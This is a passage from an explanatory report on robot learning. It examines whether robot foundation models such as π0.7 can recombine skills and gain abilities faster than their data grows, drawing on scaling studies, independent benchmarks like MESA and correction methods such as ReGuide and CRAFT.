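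The researchers also do not say whether they spent as much time finding good wordings for π0.5 and π0.6. The older models follow instructions poorly, which probably explains much of their failure on the coached appliance tasks. But if the coaches refined their commands while working with π0.7, those commands were suited to π0.7, and part of the performance gap may come from the wording.

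## Has anyone measured robots' abilities growing faster than data?

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to show the number of new tasks a robot can do growing faster than its training data. Several studies have plotted robots' performance against the amount of training data, but most measure prediction error or success on tasks the robots were trained on.

A direct test would need a large pool of tasks that appear nowhere in the training data. Researchers would train the same model on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of recordings, try every task with each version, and count the tasks it can do. They would have to fix the wording of the instructions beforehand, since half an hour of rewording took the air fryer task from 5% to 95%. They could then work out the gain per added hour,

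*g* = (*N*₂ − *N*₁) / (*D*₂ − *D*₁)

where *N* is the number of new tasks the robot can do and *D* is the hours of data. Levine's claim predicts that *g* rises as the data grow. If *g* stays the same, growth is linear, and if it falls, returns are diminishing.

The pool of tasks has to be large so that the robot does not run out of new ones, as it nearly did in the Berkeley experiment. The mixture of data should also stay the same at every dataset size. Otherwise a change in quality or variety could explain the result.

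### Physical Intelligence's two data experiments

Ai and colleagues varied π0.7's training data in two experiments, but neither meets these conditions. In the first, they ranked people's demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They then trained eight models from scratch, using the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations, or all of them, each with and without episode metadata.

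With metadata, the robot kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the added demonstrations were worse on average, while without metadata, more data could make the robot perform worse. This is good evidence that metadata makes poor demonstrations usable. But folding laundry is a trained task, so the improvement doesn't show how many new tasks the robot could do. The quantity and quality of the data also changed together, and the largest dataset was only about 3.3 times the size of the smallest.

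The second experiment did use new tasks, a selection of the short ones such as scooping rice and wiping headphones. The researchers trained one model without the 20% of the data with the most diverse tasks and another without a random 20%, so both had the same amount of data. On every task, the model missing the most diverse data did significantly worse than both the model missing random data and the one trained on all the data.

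Ai and colleagues show these results in a bar chart, and their discussion mentions no loss from the random cut. Any loss was clearly smaller than the loss from removing the varied data. This fits Levine's emphasis on variety and suggests that volume alone matters much less. If the number of tasks a robot can do grew in proportion to the volume of data, a 20% cut should remove about 20% of them, and if it grew as the volume to the power 1.5, about 28%. But a random cut hardly reduces variety, because it thins out the recordings of each task and leaves nearly every task in place. If a task has ten recordings, the chance of losing all ten is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

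The comparison still gives no growth rate, because the researchers tested only two levels of variety and did not report how many different tasks each dataset contained. The most varied fifth of the data may also have included the recordings most similar to the test tasks, such as somebody wiping a phone. Without those recordings, even a model that cannot recombine skills would perform worse. A better comparison would remove an equally varied fifth that has no close matches to the test tasks.

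### A threshold for learning from people

In an earlier study from the company, *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, including Levine, varied diversity in more steps. They asked when a robot model becomes able to learn from videos of people.

The researchers prepared six starting models based on π0.5. One had no robot training at all. Four had trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the available combinations of scene and task, recorded on the types of robot used in the tests. The sixth had trained on all of that plus recordings from other robots. They then fine-tuned each model in two ways, either on robot recordings of the most similar task or on an equal mix of those recordings and videos of people. The people wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and software converted their hand movements into the format used for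 a robot's gripper positions. Three of the tests had three hours of video each, and the fourth had five.

Each test contained something that only the videos had shown. With the most varied starting model, the videos helped in all four.

| Test | Shown only in the videos | Score without videos | Score with videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
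| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The starting models with 0% or 25% of the robot data could not benefit from the videos. On the dresser, the videos brought no gain up to the 50% model and may have done harm. Gains were significant at 75% and 100%, and data from other robots increased them further. Kareer and colleagues conclude that models become able to learn from people once diversity passes a critical threshold.

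Of the company's own results, this is the closest to the threshold Levine describes, since the same few hours of video helped more as the robot data became more varied. Some of the suddenness may come from the scoring, because the spice rack and dresser tests counted only complete successes. But the egg and table tests gave credit for each object, and the videos helped there too.

The egg test also shows a limit. Without the videos, the robot could pick up eggs and put them in cartons, but it placed them at random. More varied training did not fix this, and the robot's score levelled off. It lacked the rule that eggs of different colours go in different cartons, which it learned from five hours of video made for that test. If every new task needs its own few hours of video, the number of tasks a robot can do grows only in proportion to the amount of video. That number would grow faster if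 each new task needed less video than the last, but Kareer and colleagues did not vary the amount of video per task.

### What Generalist's curves measure

The robotics company Generalist has published results that look more like the growth curves of language models. A power law in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, a post from November 2025, predicts how well a model will do after fine-tuning from the amount of data in its earlier, general training:

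*L*(*D*) = (*D*_c / *D*)^*α*

*L* is the error in predicting the next movement, *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences, and *D*_c and *α* are constants fitted to a set of tasks. Every tenfold increase in data multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^−*α*. The returns diminish as they do in Chinchilla, so this result neither supports Levine's claim nor rules it out.

Generalist also plotted prediction error on a long task that it had withheld from training. Its models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving, while one with 1 billion stopped early. But better predictions on a new task do not always lead to better performance. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), a study of models that learn from ordinary video, found that more training data improved the models' predictions but produced no significant trend when they planned a robot's movements.

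Generalist also measured success on real robots. More general training raised it, but only after engineers had fine-tuned the models on 5.6 to more than 550 hours of recordings of the tasks being tested.

The same is true of GEN-1, which Generalist announced in April 2026. Its general training used more than half a million hours of data from devices worn by people, and no robot data. Engineers then added about an hour of robot data for each task.

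| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

GEN-0 had 270,000 hours of data. If data explained the whole improvement, those hours would have added about 17 percentage points per 100,000 hours, and the next 230,000 hours about 15 points per 100,000. That is close to linear, but success cannot rise above 100%. Generalist also changed the training methods, the computing power and the way the model runs, so we can't tell from these figures how much the extra data contributed.

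GEN-1.5, from August 2026, comes closer to testing new tasks. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes how engineers put a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds into the model's short-term memory, and the robot attempted the task with no further training. It averaged 59% success across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. After ten small updates on five minutes of demonstrations, the average rose to 83%. The company had not deliberately put these tasks in the training data.

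Generalist believes that beyond "a certain threshold of pretraining" the time needed to teach a new task becomes negligible. This suggests another way for abilities to accelerate. A company with *B* hours for teaching can teach *B*/*c* tasks if each takes *c* hours, so the number rises as *c* falls. Between GEN-1 and GEN-1.5, *c* dropped from about an hour to five minutes or less. But the GEN-1 results were on harder jobs and with 99% success, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Generalist's curve for GEN-1.5 shows prediction error over eight months of training, during which the company also changed the model's design. The curve does not show how the 59% depends on data.

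GEN-1.5 also gave an unusually clear example of recombination. Engineers gave it one demonstration of unzipping a pencil pouch and a separate one of taking money out of the pouch. The robot did both in sequence, adding movements between them that were in neither demonstration. If any two demonstrations could be joined like this, 20 of them would give 380 ordered pairs, though many pairs would make no sense. Generalist gives no success rate for chained tasks.

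### The nearest thing to a direct test

The robot maker AgiBot came closest to plotting success on a fixed set of tasks against data. Its paper *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes a model that predicts how the scene will look, then works out the movements that lead there. The research team trained four versions on 300, 1,200, 5,000 and 30,000 hours of recordings. Each larger dataset included all of the smaller ones, and the team kept the mixture as similar as possible. Two types of robot then attempted 100 short tasks, ten times each, with no fine-tuning.

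With 100 tasks, the average success rate as a percentage equals the equivalent number of whole tasks. The gains per 1,000 hours below follow from the published rates.

| Hours of data | First robot: success | Gain per added 1,000 hours | Second robot: success | Gain per added 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | | 13.4% | |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 6.1 tasks | 21.0% | 8.4 tasks |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 1.2 tasks | 23.5% | 0.7 tasks |
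| 30,000 | 44.1% | 0.7 tasks | 31.1% | 0.3 tasks |

The gain per hour fell at every step on both robots, the opposite of what Levine predicts. The limit of 100 tasks does not explain the early fall. Between 1,200 and 5,000 hours, the first robot gained fewer than five tasks. At its initial pace, it would have gained about 23 and still had more than half the set left to learn.

The results look better when measured per tenfold increase in data. Up to 5,000 hours, the first robot gained about 8 tasks per tenfold increase, and between 5,000 and 30,000 hours the rate rose to about 22. The number of tasks it completed at least once rose from 39 to 76. So progress showed no sign of levelling off, though it was much slower than linear.

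The hours in the table cover only the last stage of training. All four versions started from the same components, which had already been trained on 39,000 hours of video and 32,000 hours of robot movements. The largest version therefore had far less than a hundred times the total data of the smallest. Training also stopped after one pass through the data or when the computing budget ran out, so the largest version may not have used all its recordings. Either could hide some of the benefit of more data.

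A bigger problem for testing Levine's argument is that the tasks were new only in part. The rooms, lighting and objects did not appear in training, but the skills did. In fact, success depended heavily on how much data each skill had. Across 19 groups of skills, the AgiBot team fitted

ln( *s* / (1 − *s*) ) = constant + 1.94 × log₁₀ *h*

where *s* is the success rate and *h* the hours of recordings of that kind of skill. Ten times as many hours multiplies the odds of success by about 7. A skill with a 10% success rate would rise to about 44%, and with ten times more data again, to about 84%. Even at very low success rates, where this curve is steepest in proportion, success grows roughly as *h* to the power 0.84, slightly slower than the data.

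The model had 824 hours of data on wiping and succeeded at it 77% of the time. It had 65 hours on sweeping, which uses similar movements, and succeeded 3% of the time. If the model reused skills freely, the wiping data should have helped more with sweeping. Sweeping may be harder, and a correlation between skills cannot rule that out. But the result suggests that, for this model, data on one skill was a poor substitute for data on another.

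Transfer between robots worked better. The second robot supplied less than 2% of the data in the final stage and had only 1.2 hours of its own recordings of flipping objects, yet it flipped objects successfully 20% of the time. This agrees with the π0.7 results, in which transferring a known skill to another robot was easier than working out an unfamiliar long task.

### Other scaling studies

Dyna Robotics trained a model on much more data, all of it first-person video of people. Dyna Robotics (2026) claimed in its August announcement that robot performance improves "smoothly and predictably" with every added hour of video, without reaching a plateau. The newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* gives the scores on 14 tasks after further training on robot data: 20% with 1,000 hours of video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million.

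Performance kept improving, but each gain took much more video than the one before. The first 8-point gain took 9,000 more hours, and the last took 900,000. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, seems to have a threshold, since it stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours and then reached 90% at a million. If it is one of the 14 tasks and they all count equally, it accounts for more than 6 of the last 8 points, and the other 13 tasks hardly improved in the final step.

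Academic studies mostly find diminishing returns too, though they usually test something narrower:

- In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), success at folding clothes rose from 34% with 30 hours of demonstrations to 84% with 120, then stood at 82% with 160.
- In *The Curse of Precision* (2026), the failure rate on three trained tasks fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. The amount of data needed also rose very steeply as the required precision approached a limit.
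- For *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), researchers trained 76 models to throw away rubbish or fetch drinks, with up to 16 objects in training, and tested them on 16 others. More variety always helped, but each added object helped less.
- In *EgoScale* (2026), prediction error fell in an almost perfectly straight line against the logarithm of the hours of human video. Robots also completed more of their tasks after further training.

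The first two studies have little bearing on Levine's claim, because success on a fixed trained task has to level off. *Choose What to Manipulate* is more relevant because it tested unfamiliar objects, but its robots did only two jobs, and a new object in a known job adds much less than a new combination of skills. Of these studies, only the small simulated experiment by Wang and colleagues counted how many held-out combinations a robot could do as its training became more varied. In that experiment, growth was close to linear after a threshold.

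### The missing internet of robot actions

Even if Levine is right that robots' abilities can grow faster than their data, robots may not have enough data to benefit much, since they have no equivalent of the text on the web.

Suppose a language model trains on 15 trillion word fragments, or about 11 trillion words. Somebody reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 750 million hours to read them all, which is 1,500 times GEN-1's half a million hours. Generalist was collecting more than 10,000 hours a week when it announced GEN-0. At that rate, it would take over 1,400 years to reach 750 million hours.

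However, an hour of reading is hardly equivalent to an hour of folding shirts. At 50 movement commands a second, half a million hours of robot data contain 90 billion commands, which shrinks the gap to about 170 times. But one command is usually almost the same as the next, so this count overstates how much information the robot data contain. The comparison also assumes that robots need as much data as language models, which nobody has established.

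Companies have made rapid progress by no longer relying on robots to collect data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* learned from over 100,000 hours of movements that people recorded with hand-held devices. Generalist headed a section of its GEN-0 post "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", but also reported there that quality and diversity matter more than volume. We therefore cannot judge whether the shortage is over from the number of hours alone.

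Recombining skills would reduce the data needed, but this reply assumes what the experiments are supposed to establish. And AgiBot's robots still did badly at skills that had few recordings of their own.

Human video is a stronger reply because there is already direct evidence for it. Kareer and colleagues found that videos of people were nearly as useful as recordings from the robot itself on the egg and dresser tests. On table clearing they were much less useful, scoring 25% against 65% for robot recordings. People had to make these videos specially, repeating each task for the camera and keeping their hands in view, so they were unlike ordinary home videos, though still cheaper than teleoperation. The model also still had to learn from robot data when to open and close its gripper.

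Robots at work could eventually supply far more data. A thousand robots working 16 hours a day would record 5.8 million hours a year, more than ten times GEN-1's dataset. They would also record their own mistakes. According to *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation*, once folding had levelled off at about 84%, the remaining failures came from situations that only the robot got itself into. More expert demonstrations could not fix these failures, so people had to step in and correct the robot.

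But a thousand robots packing the same box would add little variety. The robots would need many different jobs to help with recombination, but customers will mostly give them jobs they can already do reliably.

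## Do robot models recombine skills in independent tests?

As of early December 2026, nobody outside Physical Intelligence appears to have published a test of π0.7. Outside researchers have tested its predecessors, especially π0.5, and models from other developers. These models often fail when familiar objects, places or steps appear in new combinations.

Independent tests matter because Physical Intelligence compared π0.7 mainly with its own models. As The Decoder points out, even the claim that one general model matches specialists is based on a comparison with the company's π*0.6. The company also chose the tasks, instructions and scoring rules.

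A standard benchmark would solve much of this problem, but robotics hardly has one. In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) observe that the leading developers all use different base models, training data and test procedures, so nobody can tell which design choices matter. Many researchers still use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks on which the best models succeed more than 98% of the time.

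Comparisons on real robots depend on people's time. On RoboArena, a shared testing platform, volunteers compare pairs of models without knowing which is which. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, volunteers often did not finish their assigned tests, and the leaderboard now marks models with few trials. Levine and Finn also co-wrote the platform's paper, *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues), so the platform is not fully independent of Physical Intelligence.

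As of 5 December, a leaderboard run by the chip maker NVIDIA for a set of 120 simulated tasks listed success rates of 5.0% for π0 and 28.0% for π0.5. It did not list π0.7, probably because that model isn't publicly available. Physical Intelligence shares its models through *openpi*, which appears to offer only π0, a variant called π0-FAST, and π0.5.

### A separate test for each kind of novelty

Wilcox and colleagues released MESA in November 2026 to find out how often robot models fail and where. It consists of simulated tabletop tasks for one arm and for two. All models train on the same demonstrations. The single-arm set has 7,000 demonstrations of 70 tasks, most of which software generated by adapting and joining pieces of a small number of human demonstrations.

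Every scene contains several objects that the robot could plausibly move, so it has to use the instruction to determine its task. To check this, the researchers gave π0.5 random instructions, and its success rate fell sharply.

They also recorded when a robot completed a different task from the one it was given. The language-following rate is

*L* = *S* / (*S* + *D*)

where *S* is the share of attempts in which the robot did the right task and *D* the share in which it did a wrong one. If a robot does the right task in 40% of attempts, a wrong one in 10% and nothing in the other 50%, then *L* is 80%. The rate separates a robot that moves well but picks the wrong object from one that rarely finishes anything.

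The following results are for π0.5 with a single arm, after fine-tuning on the shared demonstrations. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the formula.

| What was new | Success | Language following | Did a wrong task | Completed no task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the layout and surrounding objects | 62.8% | 87.6% | 9% | 28% |
| The side of the table | 68.6% | 84.5% | 13% | 19% |
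| The particular object, such as another mug | 55.4% | 76.9% | 17% | 28% |
| The combination of known steps | 46.7% | 81.5% | 11% | 43% |
| The category of object | 26.4% | 44.1% | 33% | 40% |

π0.5 was the best of the seven models that the researchers fine-tuned, and it does recombine skills to some extent. On new combinations it did the wrong task about as rarely as on trained ones, but it much more often finished nothing. With new categories of object, it did a wrong task more often than the right one. Wilcox and colleagues caution that an attempt in which the robot finishes nothing is ambiguous, because it may have reached for the wrong object and then dropped it.

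Some of the drop from 62.8% to 46.7% may be due to longer tasks rather than recombination. Some of the new combinations involve more steps, such as putting away two objects in a row, and each added step is another chance to fail.

### A language model as a yardstick

Another MESA experiment helps separate difficulty from novelty. The researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol, a general language model, control the two-armed robot without any of the training demonstrations. The model received camera images and the arms' positions, and output target positions for the grippers.

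| Two-armed tasks | π0.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 68.7% | 41.2% |
| New combinations of known steps | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| New categories of object | 18.6% | 52.4% |

The "trained" tasks were as new to the language model as the others, so the differences in its scores reflect how hard the tasks are. Its score was about 16% lower, in relative terms, on the new combinations than on the "trained" tasks. If π0.5's score had fallen by the same proportion, it would have been about 58% instead of 37.5%. By this estimate, the unfamiliar combinations account for about 20 of the 31 points π0.5 lost, and harder tasks account for the rest.

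The estimate is rough because different tasks are hard for the two models. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded at 64% of the trained pick-and-place tasks but only 13% of those with doors, drawers and similar moving parts. The estimate is also rough because GPT-6.1 Sol had only ten attempts per task, compared with 50 for π0.5.

The language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did not get worse on new categories of object, whereas π0.5's success rate fell by almost three quarters. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that openly available robot models still need to get much better at matching words to unfamiliar objects. But GPT-6.1 Sol typically spent 13 times as long reasoning as the robot spent moving, so it could not have controlled a robot in real time.

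Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, found the same division between understanding and movement on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. GPT-6 Astra, with no robot-specific fine-tuning, succeeded in an average of 22.5% of attempts, more than any of 40 public robot models. π0.5 reached 6.9%. Astra stacked blocks according to a verbal description in 40% of attempts, compared with 2.7% for the best robot model. Building a tower takes more precise movements, and there Astra succeeded in 2% of attempts and the best robot model in 78.7%. The comparison favours Astra somewhat, because it received written descriptions of each task that the robot models did not.

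### Over ten times as many tasks

Wilcox and colleagues also tested whether more varied training helps. They added ten demonstrations each of 736 more tasks to the single-arm training set, which roughly doubled the number of demonstrations and raised the number of tasks from 70 to 806.

The models did not improve consistently. On new combinations, π0.5 fell from 46.7% to 45.6% and π0 rose from 27.5% to 28.8%. On new categories of object, π0.5 fell from 26.4% to 23.0%. The only clear improvement was π0's rise from 42.2% to 54.4% on moving objects to the other side of the table.

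This is weaker evidence than it first seems against Levine's expectation that varied data will matter most. The researchers kept the amount of training fixed, so a model that saw the extra tasks spent about half as much time on the original ones. The extra tasks also used the same verbs with different objects, so they could teach the robot about more things to put in a drawer but added no new skills to combine.

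More importantly, the researchers added the tasks during fine-tuning, whereas a robot foundation model learns mostly during its earlier, general training. MESA provides some support for Levine about that earlier stage, because π0.5, which had the better general training, did better with ten demonstrations per task than π0 did with 100.

To isolate the effect of π0's general training on robots, the researchers also trained a network with the same design but without that training. On new combinations with a single arm, this network scored 17.7% and π0 scored 27.5%. With two arms, the network scored 17.9% and π0 scored 18.4%. General robot training therefore helped recombination considerably on the single-arm robot but hardly at all on the two-arm robot, although π0's training data included robots similar to both.

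### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, February 2026) shows how completely recombination can fail. The model, SmolVLA, had the simple task of using a simulated arm to grasp one of five objects on a table, such as an apple or a mug. Each object appeared in three of five places in training and in the other two in the test. Training therefore covered every object and every place, but only 15 of the 25 object-place pairs.

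| SmolVLA | Trained pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the right object | 44% | 0% |
| Ended within 5 cm of the right object | 100% | 2% |
| Grasped any object | 57% | 31% |

The robot failed all 100 attempts, so its true success rate is unlikely to be above about 4%. It could still grasp things, but it went to the wrong place. In training, it had apparently learned to look for each object in only three places. The complete failure is striking because Uselis and colleagues found that image networks trained on a similar share of combinations still named new combinations correctly more than half the time.

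SmolVLA has only 450 million parameters, about a tenth as many as π0.7, and Emukpere and colleagues did not test π0.5 on the held-out pairs. They tested both models on a harder version in which objects could be anywhere on the table. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 left SmolVLA at 1% to 2% and raised π0.5 only from 4% to 6%. This is weak evidence of what π0.5 can do at its best, because they retrained only the part that generates movements.

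The same two models score 87% and 97.5% on LIBERO, where objects stay close to fixed positions. High scores there are therefore poor evidence that a model locates the object named in the instruction.

### The right movement towards the wrong object

If a robot knows how to grasp but goes to the wrong object, it might succeed once something directs it to the right one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, tested this idea in September 2026. They write the chance of completing a step as

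P(success) = P(right target) × P(success | right target)

and argue that new combinations mainly reduce the first factor.

Researchers changed one thing at a time in LIBERO tasks: the object to move, its destination or the surrounding scene. In other cases, they substituted an object the robot had never handled. π0.5 succeeded in 94.0% of the original tasks but only 39.0% of the changed ones. The success rate fell from 86.0% to 8.5% for π0, and from 97.6% to 14.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, a model from another group.

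Their remedy, ReGuide, is software that runs alongside the robot model and requires no retraining. It works as follows:

1. A separate program locates the object or destination named in the instruction.
2. ReGuide adds up the model's next few movement commands to predict where the gripper is heading.
3. If the gripper is heading for something else or making no progress, ReGuide moves it to a position near the right target, at an angle typical of the training demonstrations.
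4. The unchanged robot model takes over again and does the grasping or placing.

With ReGuide, OpenVLA-OFT rose from 14.0% to 70.8% on the changed tasks, the largest gain. π0.5 rose from 39.0% to 94.5%. In these tests, the simulator supplied the objects' exact positions. When ReGuide located the objects with cameras instead, π0.5 still reached 87.5%.

The researchers also trained π0.5 on 250 demonstrations of five tasks with a real robot arm. The robot succeeded in 15 of 100 attempts at new tasks without ReGuide, and in 90 of 100 with it. Twenty attempts in each set used an object that was not in the demonstrations. In the other 80, which were true recombinations, ReGuide raised the number of successes from 7 to 73.

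A further experiment shows that the robot model's own skill was still necessary. The researchers let ReGuide bring the gripper to the object but then replaced π0.5's movements with a simple routine that lowered the gripper and closed it. Success fell from 94.5% to 38.1%.

However, besides pointing at the target, ReGuide keeps the arm at a safe height while it carries an object, and can release the object if the robot hesitates. Without this help after each handover, π0.5 scored 84.6%. A robot with ReGuide also doesn't recombine skills by itself, since the software decides which object goes with which movement. The results show that π0.5 has the skills it needs to recombine, but often fails to select the right ones.

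π0.7's subgoal images may help for a similar reason, since they also show the model where to go. Some of its success may therefore come from better guidance, which even an older model can use.

### Learning new combinations from the same demonstrations

ReGuide corrects a model while it runs. *Same Scene, Different Task* (Yang, Na and colleagues, October 2026) showed that changing how a model is trained can also help, without recordings of the new combinations. The 16 tasks combined four cubes with four plates in the same four colours. The demonstrations covered only the four tasks in which the cube and plate matched. This resembles the Berkeley experiment in which Wang and colleagues always paired the same object, container and button.

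After ordinary fine-tuning, π0.5's success rate was 100% on the trained tasks and 8.4% on the other 12. Yang and colleagues attribute such failures to a visual shortcut. In training, a yellow cube in the gripper always went to the yellow plate, so the model could place it correctly without using the instruction.

Their method, CRAFT, removes the shortcut by changing the instruction while keeping the image. Suppose the robot is holding the yellow cube, and the instruction now says to put it on the green plate. No recording shows that movement, but other recordings show the robot placing a green cube on the green plate. CRAFT uses them in three steps:

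1. A vision-language model divides the demonstrations into skills, such as "place on the green plate".
2. The robot model learns to keep two internal summaries apart, one of the skill it needs now and one of what the cameras show. Training rewards skill summaries that still work when software swaps them between recordings of the same skill, and that do not work for other skills.
3. Software takes the skill summary produced by the changed instruction and combines it with the camera summary from a recording of the green-plate skill. The model then has to predict the movement in that recording, so it learns that the new instruction calls for this skill.

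The training error is the sum of three parts,

*L* = *L*(imitation) + *β* × *L*(skill) + *γ* × *L*(changed instruction)

where *β* and *γ* set how much the additions count. The following table shows success on untrained combinations. The three-step tasks add a button to press, and the demonstrations covered two of the eight combinations.

| Model | Two steps, ordinary | Two steps, CRAFT | Three steps, ordinary | Three steps, CRAFT |
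|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8.4% | 84.2% | 0.7% | 62.6% |
| π0 | 2.8% | 64.3% | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.1% | 72.1% | 1.1% | 31.9% |

On a real robot, π0.5's successes at new combinations rose from 9 to 43 in 60 attempts, and it did equally well with both methods on the combinations it was trained on. The changed instructions were essential, since π0.5 scored 0.3% on new two-step combinations when the researchers kept only the skill summaries.

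CRAFT works only if the steps always come in the same order and every skill appears in the demonstrations, so it would not have taught a robot to work out how to use an air fryer. Within those limits, the same models learned far more from the same recordings with CRAFT, which shows that the amount of data was not the obstacle.

One comparison method may matter even more for π0.7. When Yang and colleagues used LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning that adjusts the vision-language part only slightly, π0.5 scored 46.3% on new two-step combinations, compared with 8.4% after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on four tasks had probably damaged an ability the model already had. LoRA did not help π0, which scored 1.0%, so it seems to preserve this ability only in a model that already has it.

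### Weak models, or models below the threshold?

A sceptic can conclude from these studies that recombination is weak in current robot models, and that π0.7 is an exception that nobody outside the company has confirmed. The failures occur in several models, in simulation and on real robots, and in tasks as simple as putting a yellow cube on a green plate. Outside researchers knew which combinations their demonstrations left out, but Ai and colleagues could not be certain of this for π0.7.

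Levine could reply that he would expect these failures, because SmolVLA is small and the demonstrations in these studies covered between two and 70 tasks, apart from MESA's extra 736. If recombination starts only after a model has learned from enough varied data, these experiments used too little. In the company's own tests, π0.5 also failed at coached kitchen tasks that π0.7 could do, so π0.5's failures elsewhere do not contradict the company's claims about π0.7.

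The differences between models somewhat favour Levine's reading. π0.5 and π0 are about the same size, but π0.5 had more varied general training. It recombined skills better in MESA (46.7% against 27.5%), the LIBERO tests (39.0% against 8.5%) and the cube experiment. This advantage may not come from variety, because Physical Intelligence also changed how it trained the model.

However, ReGuide and CRAFT suggest that any threshold for recombining skills doesn't depend only on data. Both brought large gains without new demonstrations, ReGuide by guiding the robot and CRAFT by making the model pay attention to its instructions. If π0.7 recombines skills better than π0.5, that could be due as much to its detailed prompts as to its larger and more varied dataset. Levine's argument would then need to change, because better prompts might bring one large improvement but not progress that keeps accelerating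 as data are added.

Another problem with the threshold is that nobody has said where it lies, so anyone can explain a model's failure by saying the model falls below it. π0.7 is the only exception, because Levine was discussing that model when he made his claim about abilities outgrowing data.

The cube experiment would therefore be an easy first test. It needs only four cubes, four plates and 80 demonstrations, and there is already a result to compare against: π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 60 attempts at new combinations. Outside researchers could test π0.7 with the same full fine-tuning and also without any, since the company says the model no longer needs it. If π0.7 succeeded in 45 of the 60 attempts under both conditions, it would clearly differ from π0.5. If it succeeded only without fine-tuning, the narrow demonstrations would explain much of the failure in the outside studies. About nine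 successes under both conditions would support the sceptic.

Even with a good result, π0.7 might have seen similar pairings in its general training. To find out, Physical Intelligence would have to withhold chosen combinations from the start, train versions of the model on increasingly varied data while keeping the prompts and the total amount of data the same, and let outsiders run the tests. If Levine is right, the gap in performance between trained and withheld combinations should shrink quickly once variety passes some level. If the gap stays about as wide in the most varied version, π0.7's success on apparently new tasks probably depended on close matches in its data.

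## How close is this to a general robot brain?

Physical Intelligence regards π0.7 as an "early but meaningful step" toward a general-purpose robot brain, according to TechCrunch's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup* (2026). This would be a single model that could run any robot and take on an unfamiliar task when someone describes the task or coaches the robot through it. Other firms could use this model as a common base for their own robots.

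### A shared layer for other firms' robots

Physical Intelligence's *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (February 2026) explains this vision by comparing robotics with software. A developer whose app has to understand language sends requests to an existing language model through an API, an interface that lets one program use another, instead of training a new model. "Robotics is not like this, yet," the company wrote. A firm that wants a robot to pack boxes must first build its own controllers and data systems and train its own models, and parts of that work are still open research problems.

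In *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors, Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg argued that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. If so, one better model could improve many existing machines at once. Levine also prefers a general layer to a single product, and he expects the next model to be trained on the experience of robots at work.

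A shared layer would save effort even if models could not recombine skills. Suppose a new use of a robot takes *h* hours of recordings from scratch, but only *c* hours on top of a general model that took *B* hours to train. For *N* uses, the totals are

*N* × *h* without the general model, and *B* + *N* × *c* with it

If *h* is 100 hours, *c* is 10 and *B* is 50,000, all invented values, the general model saves data overall from about the 556th use onwards. But somebody still has to record ten hours of data for every new use. Recombination could bring *c* close to zero for any job whose parts the model can already perform, and the user would need to give only an instruction or a short coaching session.

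### One model in place of many specialists

There is good evidence that one model can do the work of many on familiar tasks. Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with three groups of specialists in 14 tests.

| Specialists | Tasks | How π0.7 compared |
|---|---|---|
| π*0.6, trained by reinforcement learning | T-shirts and shorts; more varied laundry; espresso; box building | Competitive on all four, with more successes per hour on varied laundry and boxes |
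| π0.6, fine-tuned on demonstrations | Making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt inside out, driving through a door, slicing a zucchini, peeling fruit and vegetables, replacing a trash bag | Closely matched them |
| π0.6 with memory, fine-tuned | Swapping three mugs, finding an object, scooping coffee, cleaning a window | Similar or better |

The number of successes per hour is 60 × *s* / *τ*, where *s* is the success rate and *τ* is the minutes per attempt. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time and takes three minutes per attempt averages 18 successes per hour, while one that succeeds 80% of the time and takes two minutes averages 24. A robot can therefore lead on this measure through speed alone, and π0.7's lead on laundry and boxes seems to come mainly from speed.

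π0.7 had trained on the π*0.6 specialists' own attempts, so the comparison with them shows that one model can hold the skills of several specialists, but not that it would have acquired those skills without them. For a new job that demands speed and precision, engineers may still have to train a specialist first and then add its attempts to the next general model. They would have fewer models to maintain, but each demanding skill would keep its own cost.

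The researchers also built all the specialists on the older π0.6. Specialists fine-tuned from π0.7 would be a harder comparison and might still beat the general model.

### What customers had in late 2026

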